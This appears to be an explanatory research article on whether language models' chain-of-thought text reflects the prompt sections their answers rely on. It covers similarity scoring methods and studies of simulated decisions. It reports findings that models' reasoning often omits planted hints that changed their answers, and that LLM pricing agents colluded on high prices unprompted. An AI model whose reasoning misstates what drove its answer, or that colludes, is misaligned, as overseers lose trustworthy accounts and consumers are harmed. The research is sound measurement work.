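# Does a language model's reasoning text reflect the inputs it relies on? Comparing chain of thought with sections of the prompt

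## Prompt sections, reasoning text and what it means to rely on an input

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it, so any intermediate steps it writes become part of the input for the answer. People often read these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. This reading is especially appealing when the model makes a choice based on a long prompt with distinct parts, because the reasoning then seems to show which part was decisive.

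Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a chain of thought as a series of intermediate natural-language steps that lead to the final output. When they placed eight worked solutions before the question, a model with 540 billion parameters produced such steps and set a new record on a benchmark of maths word problems. They called the text an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that what the model computes to reach its answer remained an open question.

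Newer models need no worked examples, because developers train them to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how one company did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The company rewarded its first model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the designated tags, but not for the content of that reasoning. Accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the successor, R1, the company added rewards for keeping to one language and for harmless content. These rewards do affect the reasoning, but none of them depends on whether it correctly describes how the model reached the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) notes that models trained to reason now dominate benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. These models produce reasoning text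 because writing it helps them get answers right. The text may also be an accurate account of what produced the answer, but the training described here does not reward that accuracy.

### A commuter's choice

Suppose a researcher has a model simulate a commuter who must choose between bus and train. The prompt has three sections:

- The *role profile* describes a 45-year-old teacher who watches her spending and likes to read on the way to work.
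- The *history* lists her last five bus trips, three of which ended more than ten minutes late.
- The *options* are a bus that costs €2 and takes 40 minutes, and a train that costs €4 and takes 25.

The model writes a paragraph of reasoning and picks the train. The researcher wants to know which section drove the choice.

Transport researchers already build prompts much like this one. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a system that turns survey variables into text, shows a model examples that include people's past choices, and predicts how they will travel. The review credits the system with superior interpretability because of its written explanations. Vu, Gaudou and Oberoi (2025) simulated five residents of Toulouse for a month in *Modeling realistic human behavior using generative agents in a multimodal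 transport system*. Each prompt combined the planned activity, the resident's identity and traits, remembered trips and a few candidate routes. In one sample output, the model picks the second of three routes because it stays within a 20-minute walking limit and starts with the bus that past experience had shown to be the most reliable.

Vu and colleagues made a word cloud of the model's reasoning to find out what mattered to the simulated residents. They took its most prominent words, including "walking time", "transfer", "reliable" and "aligns preferences", as evidence of the key factors behind the residents' choices. But their prompt instructed the model to consider reliability, walking distances, the number of transfers and personal preferences. A model that merely worked through these instructions would produce much the same word cloud, regardless of what determined its choice of route.

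### Mention and reliance

Mentioning an input is easy to confuse with relying on it. The reasoning *mentions* an input when it repeats or refers to something in a prompt section. The answer *relies* on an input when changing that input would change the answer or its probability. Mentions can be found by reading the reasoning, but testing reliance normally requires running the model again, because reliance depends on what the model would have done with a different prompt.

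Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turned this idea into a test. They asked a model a question and included a piece of information pointing to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. Then they removed the information and sampled four more answers. If the model had first given the suggested answer, and at most one of the four new answers matched it, they counted the information as influential. If three or four matched, they counted it as non-influential, since the model usually gave the same answer without it. They left cases with two matches unscored.

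The test is stricter than the definition of reliance above. If the history of late buses raises the chance of the train from 80% to 95%, the answer relies on that history in the sense that the probability shifts, yet a test with four samples will usually classify the history as non-influential. Reliance also depends on which change is considered. Raising the train fare by ten cents may not affect the choice, while raising it to €12 would, so asking whether the answer relies on the fare means asking about a particular alternative fare.

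A model can rely on an input, mention it in its reasoning text, do both, or do neither. In each case below, the model has picked the train, and the input is the history of late buses.

| | The answer relies on the history | The answer does not rely on the history |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasoning mentions the history** | The reasoning cites the late buses. With the history deleted, the model picks the bus. | The reasoning cites the late buses. With the history deleted, the model still picks the train. |
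| **The reasoning does not mention the history** | The reasoning discusses only journey times. With the history deleted, the model picks the bus. | The reasoning discusses only journey times. With the history deleted, the model still picks the train. |

Both cells in a row can contain identical reasoning. A score computed only from that reasoning and the prompt therefore cannot distinguish the two cells in a single run. The score could still be useful evidence if mention and reliance tend to occur together over many runs. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer may differ between models or tasks.

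Many cases fall in the mismatched cells, at least for what models tell their users. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models to end each answer by naming any information it depended on. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of cases, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. These figures are for final answers, and reasoning text may name influential suggestions more often. They also measure explicit claims of dependence, which are stronger than mentions. The commuter's reasoning, for example, may mention the late buses and then dismiss them.

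### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two standards for judging an explanation as a whole, which earlier work had often mixed. They are *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

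The distinction matters when reasoning resembles the prompt, because details copied from the prompt make the reasoning more plausible whether or not they influenced the choice. A paragraph that cites the teacher's late buses and her habit of reading sounds more convincing than one about commuting in general. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

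A faithful explanation must do more than name the right section. The reasoning might mention the late buses as a minor drawback even though deleting them from the prompt would flip the choice. This case would fall in the top left cell of the table, but the reasoning would still misdescribe how the model chose. Jacovi and Goldberg expected almost every explanation to be unfaithful somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes, and they proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. How to measure that degree is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that researchers can observe faithfulness only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

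### Two routes from a section to the answer

A prompt section can affect the answer by two routes. It can change what the model writes in its reasoning, and the written reasoning can then change the answer. It can also act directly, because the prompt is still part of the input when the model produces its answer. For the commuter, the probability of choosing the train is

P(train | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(train | prompt, reasoning)

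where the sum runs over all the reasoning texts the model might write. The prompt appears in both factors. Deleting the late buses may alter the first, by making different reasoning likely. It may also alter the second, so that the very same paragraph leads to the train less often. Measuring how much of the effect takes the written route is the business of mediation analysis.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) shows both routes at work. Mouseli and Moayedi had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, move files, with a rule against touching locked ones. They made two versions of each test prompt that differed only in whether one file started out locked. The lock value affected what the models did even when they wrote no reasoning. Qwen3-8B moved the file in 18 of 114 cases when it was unlocked and in 4 when it was locked. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 31 of 104 cases when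 it was unlocked and in 9 when it was locked.

Then they let the models reason, and paired the history in which the file was locked with reasoning written for the unlocked version. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 cases, compared with 45 when the same reasoning was paired with the unlocked history. In this test, the history affected the models' choice of move almost entirely through the written reasoning. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered the move in at most two cases for either model, though it still shifted the probability of the move.

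Repeated facts may be a poor sign of what influenced a model's action. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences in the reasoning that stated the file's lock, the action changed in only one case. It seems to have followed the plan and conclusion of the reasoning, which need not repeat the wording of the prompt.

The balance between the routes varies with the task. In a harder version, where the lock changed once before the decision, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had earlier cut a model's reasoning short at various points and asked for the answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. They noted that reasoning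 can come before an answer without causing it. Choosing between two options, each with a fare and a journey time, probably takes less working out than algebra, so the direct route may matter more there, but this is an untested guess.

A reader of the transcript sees only the written route. The direct route runs through the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, which the transcript doesn't show. If the late buses affected the answer only by the direct route, the reasoning could be entirely about journey times, with no mention of the buses. Young found such omissions in twelve open-weight models. When a planted hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Even the written route is only partly visible, since the transcript doesn't show whether the answer depended on the reasoning.

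### Supporting a statement and causing it

The same problem arises in research on citations, which has useful terms for it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways of tracing a model's output to a source. *Corroborative* attribution means finding sources that support the statement, while *contributive* attribution means finding sources that caused the model to make it. A source that supports a sentence would support it whichever model wrote it, but whether a source contributed depends on what the particular model would have produced without it.

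Worledge and colleagues defined contribution with training data in mind. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to material in the prompt. If a passage led to a response, removing it should substantially affect that response. The paper also describes a case where corroborative and contributive attribution give different results. A model misreads a fact in its prompt and writes something false. A corroborative search finds no source, because nothing in the prompt supports the statement, while a contributive search finds the misread fact.

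In the commuter example, suppose the reasoning contains the sentence "buses are often late". The history supports it, but the model may have written it from general knowledge about buses, in which case it would have written it without the history too. Now suppose the history records three late trains, but the model misreads it and writes that three buses were late. The history caused that sentence but contradicts it. A count of shared words would still give the sentence a high score.

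Similarity between reasoning and a prompt section counts as corroborative. Worledge and colleagues class even a standard word-overlap filter as corroborative, since it selects sources by their content. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a source can support a claim without the model having used it, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about sentences that match a reference in meaning.

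Reasoning text adds a further difficulty because the output has two parts, the reasoning and the answer. The model may well have copied the sentence about late buses from the history, in which case deleting the history would remove the sentence, but the model might still choose the train. To establish reliance and not just resemblance, a researcher has to show that the section shaped the reasoning and that the reasoning shaped the answer.

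### Why compare them at all

Comparing reasoning with prompt sections is practical because a similarity score needs only the two texts. It does not require access to the model's internals, so it works for commercial models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. It also requires no new runs, so it works on stored logs, including those of models that nobody can run any more. Removal tests cost more. Checking the role profile and the history with four fresh samples each, as in the procedure of Zhou and colleagues, adds eight model calls to every decision. That is affordable for a study like the one in Toulouse, where all the runs together cost about $15, but it would make simulating a city of a million commuters nine times as expensive.

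## How similarity between reasoning and a prompt section is computed

A similarity score is a single number that measures how similar the reasoning is to one prompt section. To rank the sections from a stored log, a researcher splits the prompt, cleans the texts, scores the reasoning against each section, subtracts the similarity expected by chance, and averages the result over many runs. Choices in these steps can change which section ranks first. In the commuter example, correcting for chance moves the history of late buses from last place to first.

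### Splitting and cleaning the texts

Splitting a prompt into sections is easy when it comes from a template, because the template marks where the role profile, the history and the options begin. Instructions, such as those in the Toulouse simulation, need their own section so that the researcher can distinguish their wording from the history's. The researcher should remove headings such as "Last five bus trips", since otherwise "bus" would count as part of the history, and should also remove the final answer if it appears in the reasoning text.

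Cleaning the text before comparing it removes differences that don't matter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) did a typical minimum of cleaning, putting all text in lower case and removing punctuation before comparing a model's answers with human ones. Word-based scores often also leave out function words such as "the" and "of", and reduce words to their stems so that "cost" matches "costs". Lin tested the measures in *ROUGE*, a package for judging automatic summaries, on unaltered text, on stemmed text and on text without function words.

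Cleaning can also destroy information. Many standard lists of function words include "not", so removing them makes "not late" and "late" identical. Removing punctuation may turn a fare of €2.50 into 250. "Forty minutes" matches "40 minutes" only if the researcher converts numbers to one form. Embedding models work on ordinary sentences, so it is better to leave the text intact for them.

### Counting shared words

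The simplest scores use sets. Let R be the set of distinct content words in the reasoning and S the set in the section. Then

Jaccard(R, S) = |R ∩ S| / |R ∪ S|

Coverage(R, S) = |R ∩ S| / |S|

Jaccard overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that occur in either text. Coverage is the share of the section's words that appear in the reasoning.

Suppose the commuter's reasoning has 20 distinct content words. With invented counts for the three sections, the scores are:

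| Section | Distinct content words | Shared with the reasoning | Jaccard | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role profile | 12 | 3 | 3/29 = 0.10 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| History | 15 | 3 | 3/32 = 0.09 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| Options | 10 | 8 | 8/22 = 0.36 | 8/10 = 0.80 |

The options score highest by far on both measures, and the history scores lowest. If the reasoning had been longer, with 60 distinct words and the same matches, the Jaccard score of the options would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.13, while their coverage would have stayed at 0.80. Coverage therefore suits the comparison better, since reasoning is often much longer than the section. Its weakness is that a long, rambling text will match more of a section's words by chance.

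A related score, the overlap coefficient, divides the shared words by the size of the smaller set:

Overlap(R, S) = |R ∩ S| / min(|R|, |S|)

Every section here is smaller than the reasoning, so the coefficient equals coverage. If the history had 300 words and the reasoning stayed this short, the coefficient would instead be the share of the reasoning's words that occur in the history.

Set scores require exact matches, so they miss paraphrase. If the profile describes a teacher who "watches her spending" and the reasoning calls her "frugal", those phrases add no matches to the score. Language models do reword their input. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that models rewriting human texts systematically replaced casual words with more formal ones, for example changing "important" to "significant".

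Numbers match only as strings, so a fare of €4 is as far from €5 as from €400. A number the model calculates matches nothing. For example, if the reasoning says that the train saves 15 minutes, it has used both journey times, 40 and 25, without repeating either. Set scores also ignore order, and negation barely changes them because it usually adds only one word.

### Adding word order and word rarity

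ROUGE-L, one of Lin's measures, takes order into account through the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the section has m words and the reasoning has n, counting repeats,

recall = LCS / m

precision = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × recall × precision / (recall + β² × precision)

The parameter β sets the balance between precision and recall. In the summarisation contests for which Lin built the package, β was so large that only recall counted. When the prompt section is the reference text, recall is like coverage, except that the matching words must appear in the same order in both texts.

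Lin's example scores two sentences against "police killed the gunman". With β set to 1, ROUGE-L gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5, even though the second reverses who did what. Likewise, "the train is cheaper than the bus" scores 0.71 against "the bus is cheaper than the train" because five of the seven words match in order. ROUGE-L can also be too strict about order, because reasoning that states the history's facts in a different sequence loses credit for some of them. It misses paraphrases and treats numbers the same way set scores do.

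A simpler way to account for some of the word order is to count short word sequences. *QUDsim* (2025) describes a baseline that computes the Jaccard overlap between two text segments for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words. For example, "bus late" and "late bus" share both words but no two-word sequence.

TF-IDF adds rarity. It weights each word by how often it occurs in the text and how few other texts contain it. In the version that *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* sets out, the weight of word w in text x is

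t(w, x) = tf(w, x) × log(N / df(w))

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in x, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df is the number of those that contain the word. The similarity is the cosine between the two lists of weights:

TF-IDF cosine(R, S) = Σ t(w, R) t(w, S) / (√Σ t(w, R)² × √Σ t(w, S)²)

If all 1,000 commuter prompts in a collection mention a train, the word "train" has a weight of log(1000/1000) = 0, however often it occurs. If only 50 of them mention a teacher, each occurrence of "teacher" has a weight of log(20), or about 3. The formula therefore discounts words that the template repeats across prompts, without needing a list of words to exclude. It also makes the score sensitive to rare words, so one unusual fare that appears in both texts can dominate the result. The score still captures little or nothing of paraphrase, negation and word order.

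### Comparing meanings with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the reasoning's vector a and the section's vector b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aₖbₖ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This score can connect "frugal" with "watches her spending", and some evidence suggests that it works on reasoning text. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a test in which a language model judged whether pairs of solutions to 60 competition mathematics questions used the same reasoning. Its judgments agreed with the cosine ranking for 83.9% of pairs. It judged 90.6% of the low-similarity pairs to be different, but only 77.2% of the high-similarity pairs to be the same, so low similarity was the more reliable signal. The test was fairly easy because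 the pairs came from the top and bottom thirds of the similarity range. It also compared solutions with each other, not with a prompt.

Negation is a well-known weak point of embedding similarity. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. One model scored the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine models compared, eight scored the negation higher and one scored the two equally. A single "not" affects the score even less in a long passage. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that changes "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 with its negation.

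Much of this comes from shared wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its original meaning. An instruction to withhold a study drug and one to administer it scored 0.96. Reversed instructions had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, because changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction. Faithful rewrites had an overlap of only 0.06.

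Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap. In the two best of nine embedding set-ups, a paraphrase outscored a reversal 79–90% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The test sets had only ten pairs for each combination, but *ALEE* (2026) also found that embeddings can register negation. Across its pairs of minimally different sentences, models detected explicit negation more reliably than swapped roles or antonyms, though every model failed on some pairs. Embeddings therefore carry some information about negation and order, but wording can easily have a larger effect on the similarity score.

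If the score is meant to measure whether the reasoning mentions the history, it should be high even when the reasoning brings up the late buses only to dismiss them. But a researcher would be wrong to take that high score to mean that the reasoning agrees with the history, or that the history counted in favour of the train.

Numbers may be a bigger problem in a choice between fares and journey times. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. This task is harder than recognising a repeated number because it requires comparing 20 with 15, but a researcher who cares whether the reasoning has the right fare should still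 check the numbers separately.

Another language model can rate the similarity instead, but the ratings depend on which model is used. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), different models' scores for a sentence and its negation ranged from 18 to 52. Scores also changed with the surrounding text, even when the altered sentence was the same.

### Correcting for chance

Two texts about commuting will resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. This is clearest with embedding scores. Cao found that one family of models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to pairs of sentences that people had rated as almost unrelated. A researcher can therefore conclude little from a cosine of 0.8 between the reasoning and the history without knowing what an unrelated history would have scored.

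The mismatched baseline supplies that figure. It is the similarity between a section and reasoning from runs in which that section had different content. For run i,

excess(i) = sim(Rᵢ, Sᵢ) − average of sim(Rⱼ, Sᵢ) over mismatched runs j

The other sections should stay the same where possible. Otherwise the baseline for the history will also reflect differences in the profile or the options.

Researchers who study conversation have long used this kind of correction. *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014) measured how much people repeat each other's words and grammar in everyday conversation. The researchers built artificial conversations by pairing each person's turns with turns drawn at random from elsewhere in the collection, and even these pairs overlapped. After accounting for repeated words, they found that people reused the grammar of their partner's last turn less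 than chance would predict.

The correction can also reverse a comparison between language models. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured how much sixteen models reused the grammar of the human turn they were answering. The odds of reusing a given grammatical rule were 1.56 times as high for instruction-tuned models as for their untuned versions. But the tuned models' replies also overlapped more with an unrelated turn from another conversation, and their overlap rose less from the unrelated turn to the real one. When Eberstadt compared replies with equal numbers of distinct rules, the tuned models' odds of reuse were 0.60 times those of the untuned models.

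For the commuter, suppose the mismatched runs give the following invented baselines:

| Section | Coverage | Mismatched baseline | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role profile | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| History | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Options | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The history now ranks first. The matched reasoning contains three of its 15 words, while reasoning about a different history contains less than one on average, because a model would write few of these words without having read them. The matched reasoning contains eight words from the options, but reasoning about different options contains 7.5 on average. Those runs offered the same bus and train and changed only the train fare, so the model used most of the same words.

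The baseline for the options would be much lower if the mismatched runs had offered a bicycle and a taxi. At a baseline of 0.30, the excess would be 0.50 and the options would again rank first. The original baseline tests whether the reasoning tracks this particular train fare, while the lower one tests whether it tracks the fact that the choice is between a bus and a train. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports a milder case of the same problem. Two models swapped places in the ranking when one set of human reference answers was replaced with another, although the main conclusions held. A corrected score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states what the mismatched runs contained.

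With several role profiles, a researcher can instead check whether each text is closest to its own profile. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) describes a simulated discussion among five personas. The researchers compared each of 44 messages with all five profiles by embedding cosine and converted the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability for a message's own profile averaged 0.536, compared with 0.200 by chance. However, one persona's messages matched other profiles more often than their own.

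### Averaging over runs

A single run is weak evidence, because the excess often amounts to less than one word. If the commuter's reasoning had contained nine of the options' words instead of eight, the options' excess would have risen from 0.05 to 0.15, the same as the history's. Models also phrase their reasoning differently each time they answer the same prompt.

Averaging reduces this noise. If the excess varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 100 independent runs has a standard error of 0.015, which is small enough to distinguish an excess of 0.15 from one of 0.05. But repeated runs with the same teacher and history are not fully independent, and treating them as independent makes the average look more precise than it is. Eberstadt dealt with a similar problem by grouping replies from the same conversation when calculating standard errors.

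### What distorts the scores

Some distortions disappear with a good baseline, and others survive it.

Length affects every score. With reasoning of 20 words, the 10-word options section can reach a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.50, while the 15-word history section can reach 0.75. Coverage has no such limit, but each matching word changes it more in a short section, by 0.10 for the options and 0.07 for the history. The length of the reasoning also matters, especially when comparing conditions, because longer texts have more chances to match. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found that models wrote least when they only had to pick an answer and most when they had to pick one that another player would not. The researcher should therefore compare texts of similar length or include length in the statistical model, as Eberstadt did.

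Words that occur in more than one section create false matches. If the profile described the teacher as a regular bus passenger, every comparison of the two options would raise the profile's score through the word "bus". The remedy is to score only words that are unique to a section:

unique coverage = |R ∩ U| / |U|

where U is the set of words that occur in that section and in no other. TF-IDF achieves something similar if the collection consists of the prompt's own sections, since a word found in all three has a weight of log(3/3) = 0. This works poorly when sections overlap so much that few unique words remain. A history of past fares and journey times may have little vocabulary that the options lack.

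Naming the options raises the similarity score for the section that lists them, but a model can hardly choose between a bus and a train without naming them. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the researchers asked one model to predict another's answer from part of its reasoning. They told the predicting model that models often review all the options early on, and that it should treat such passages as neutral evidence. A researcher computing similarity can discount these mentions too, by removing the names of the options and scoring only their attributes, or by using a baseline in which the same options have different attributes.

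Restating the task is harder to correct for. Reasoning often opens with a summary of the prompt, and some designs require one. A template in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) begins by restating key information from the user's persona, the model's character and the dialogue. The prompt in *Negotiating Comfort* (2025), a simulation of neighbours setting their heating, includes the instruction "Mention how your traits influence your decision." Either design will raise the reasoning's similarity to the role profile, regardless of how the profile affects the choice.

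The mismatched baseline doesn't correct for copying. If a model copies out the history in its prompt, its reasoning will match that history much better than it matches other histories, so copying alone can raise the score well above the baseline. Dropping the opening summary and scoring the rest partly fixes this. But a fact restated in the summary can still shape the later reasoning, which may refer to it only as "this", so the score can miss its influence. It is safer to report the score both with and without the summary.

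Scoring each sentence separately shows which parts of the reasoning resemble which section of the prompt. The researcher splits the reasoning into sentences, compares each with every section and records the closest match. If only the first two sentences match the history, the model may have only summarised it. Ballestero and colleagues used a similar procedure to sort sentences by the strategy they expressed. They kept the sentences that contained synonyms of "salient", "obscure" or "randomize", turned each into a vector, and assigned it to the nearest of six reference vectors, each the average of the vectors for six sample sentences.

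Ballestero and colleagues used separate reference vectors for choosing and for avoiding a salient answer, because mentioning salience doesn't show which the model intends. A researcher could do the same for the history, with one set of sample sentences that treat the late buses as a reason to switch and another that dismisses them. Embeddings register negation weakly, so it would be wise to check a sample of the results by hand. Ballestero and colleagues also had a language model classify each text as a whole, which takes into account context that single sentences lack.

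No similarity score fully solves the opposite problem, in which the model uses a section without quoting it. A model may infer from the word "teacher" that the commuter can't arrive after the first lesson has begun, and then write only about punctuality. *DetectBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of detective puzzles built around this kind of inference. In one, a property administrator claims to have seen a man hurrying down from the victim's floor but can't say whether he had entered her room. The solver has to infer that the administrator is lying, which no sentence in the puzzle states.

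Gu and colleagues used ROUGE-L to compare the evidence that models listed with the evidence that human annotators had marked. GPT-4 scored 65.4 out of 100 even when the prompt already contained the marked evidence. When the prompt contained the correct answer instead, GPT-4 answered 99% of the questions correctly, but its evidence score was only 47.3. That gap is partly artificial, since a model that already has the answer doesn't need the evidence. Still, the evidence a model lists can overlap only modestly with the relevant passages when its answer is correct, and even when those passages are marked in the prompt. Embeddings can detect some inferences that stay close to the original meaning. To detect other inferences, a researcher has to change the section and see how the answer is affected.

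### What a corrected score establishes

A corrected score measures whether the reasoning *tracks* a section, meaning that the text changes with the section's content. If a researcher assigns histories to simulated commuters at random and the history has no effect on the reasoning, each text should on average resemble its own history no more than it resembles the others, and the average corrected score should be close to zero. A clearly positive average shows that the history influenced what the model wrote. The conclusion is weaker without random assignment. In prompts built from survey data, for example, people with many late buses may also live further from work, and the reasoning may match their history because it responds to the distance.

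Tracking is a weaker property than reliance because it concerns only the step from the prompt to the reasoning. The history's excess would be 0.15 whether or not the late buses determined the choice.

In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) measured the similarity between prompt and reasoning separately from whether the answer depended on the reasoning. They included the embedding cosine between prompt and reasoning in a score of the text's surface features. To test dependence, they replaced the model's internal activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning. In four of eight test questions, this had no measurable effect on the answer beyond that of a control replacement. The model was very small, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in current systems.

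A low score doesn't rule out reliance either, because the history can also reach the answer by the direct route.

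## What studies of reasoning text in simulated decisions have found

In the commuter example, a researcher scores one piece of reasoning against a role profile, a history and a list of options. No published study appears to have made this three-way comparison on real data. Researchers have compared reasoning with one section of the prompt, counted the reasons it gives, or tracked how its content changes with the instructions. Most analysed the text as the model wrote it, so their results mainly describe what models write about when they simulate a decision. A few also tested whether the decision depended on the reasoning.

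### Comparing reasoning with a single section

The closest study comes from the video platform Kuaishou, whose OneRec team built a model that recommends videos, advertisements, live streams and products. According to the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), the model receives a user profile and a record of past interactions, writes its reasoning, and predicts the next item. The reasoning refers to items by special codes, so the team could look up each one. They calculated

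history share = named items that occur in the user's history / all valid items named

History share differs from coverage, which measures how much of a section appears in the reasoning. If a model names a single item from a history of 500, its history share is 100% but its coverage is very low.

The team compared the model before and after a round of training on reasoning that had led to correct recommendations. They also measured whether reasoning raised or lowered the model's probability of the correct item, compared with answering directly.

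| | History share: videos | Advertisements | Live streams | Products | Average effect of reasoning on the correct item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 97.5% | 94.9% | 100% | 97.9% | Less likely in all four domains |
| After the extra training | 100% | 99.2% | 98.8% | 83.3% | More likely in all four domains |

For products, the history share fell by almost 15 percentage points, while the reasoning went from hurting the prediction to helping it. Reasoning can therefore become more useful while citing the history less strictly. The team points out that the extra training improved recommendations less for products and live streams, the two domains where the share fell, but four domains are too few to establish a link. The shares are also high partly because the prompt told the model to reason only from the user's history.

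The effect of the reasoning depended on what it was compared with. Before the extra training, the correct item was less likely with the reasoning than in the model's direct mode. But when the team kept the model in reasoning mode and added the reasoning piece by piece, starting from none, the correct item became more likely. The results differed because the model did better in direct mode than in reasoning mode with the reasoning left out.

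Counting cited items can miss important differences in reasoning, as one user in the report shows. This student mostly watched streams of established games such as *Peace Elite*, but his next video was about *Delta Force*, a new shooter. The only trace of that game in his history was a click on an advertisement. Before the extra training, the model cited his many *Peace Elite* interactions and predicted more of the same. Afterwards, it cited the click as a sign of a wider interest in tactical shooters and correctly predicted *Delta Force*. The history share was the same in both cases because the reasoning cited only items from the history. Citing a single click would also barely change coverage, even though the click was the clue that mattered for the correct prediction.

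For role profiles, the nearest equivalent is *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, which simulated a discussion and found that messages matched their own persona's profile more often than chance. The study analysed public messages, which may differ from reasoning. It also found that the five personas' messages became more alike each time a moderator asked them all a question, then drifted apart again. A shared question gives everyone the same subject, so if a simulated commuter's reasoning matches the role profile less closely after a new question, the model may just be answering the question.

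### How reasoning changes with the instructions

Other studies compare reasoning across versions of a task. Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. One version of the instructions led to higher prices and profits than another, and to reasoning that put more emphasis on avoiding price wars, in which firms keep undercutting each other.

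This correlation has at least two explanations. The instructions may have made the model write about price wars, and that reasoning may have kept prices high. Or the instructions may have raised prices directly, and the reasoning about price wars may have had no effect. To test whether the reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues inserted text about price wars into it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that prices were significantly higher after the insertion. Fish and colleagues concluded that concern about price wars partly caused the high prices.

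The experiment is stronger evidence than any comparison of texts because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. It shows that thoughts of this kind can raise prices. It doesn't show how much of the price difference between the two versions of the instructions such thoughts caused, since a planted thought may be blunter than anything the model would have written. It also doesn't show which part of the prompt leads to such thoughts when nobody plants them.

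Fish and colleagues also estimated how the models' prices responded to past prices, without using the reasoning text. The models charged more when their competitors had previously charged more, and tended to stay close to their own earlier prices. Both patterns were stronger under the instructions that produced more talk of price wars. The reasoning text and the responses to past prices therefore changed together, at least between these two sets of instructions. This does not establish whether a particular piece of reasoning that cites a rival's price goes with a stronger response to that price.

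Ballestero and colleagues applied the same method of text analysis to coordination games, using 16 models. They asked each model 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, under three conditions. The model could give any valid answer, had to match another player's answer, or had to avoid that player's answer. Each model answered each question 50 times per condition, for a total of 28,800 responses.

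The researchers selected 227,907 sentences that contained terms related to salience, obscurity or randomness, and assigned each to the nearest of the six reference vectors. When the models were free to pick or had to match the other player's answer, the great majority of these sentences favoured salient answers. When the models had to avoid the other player's answer, most of the sentences discussed obscure ones, so the reasoning was sensible for each game.

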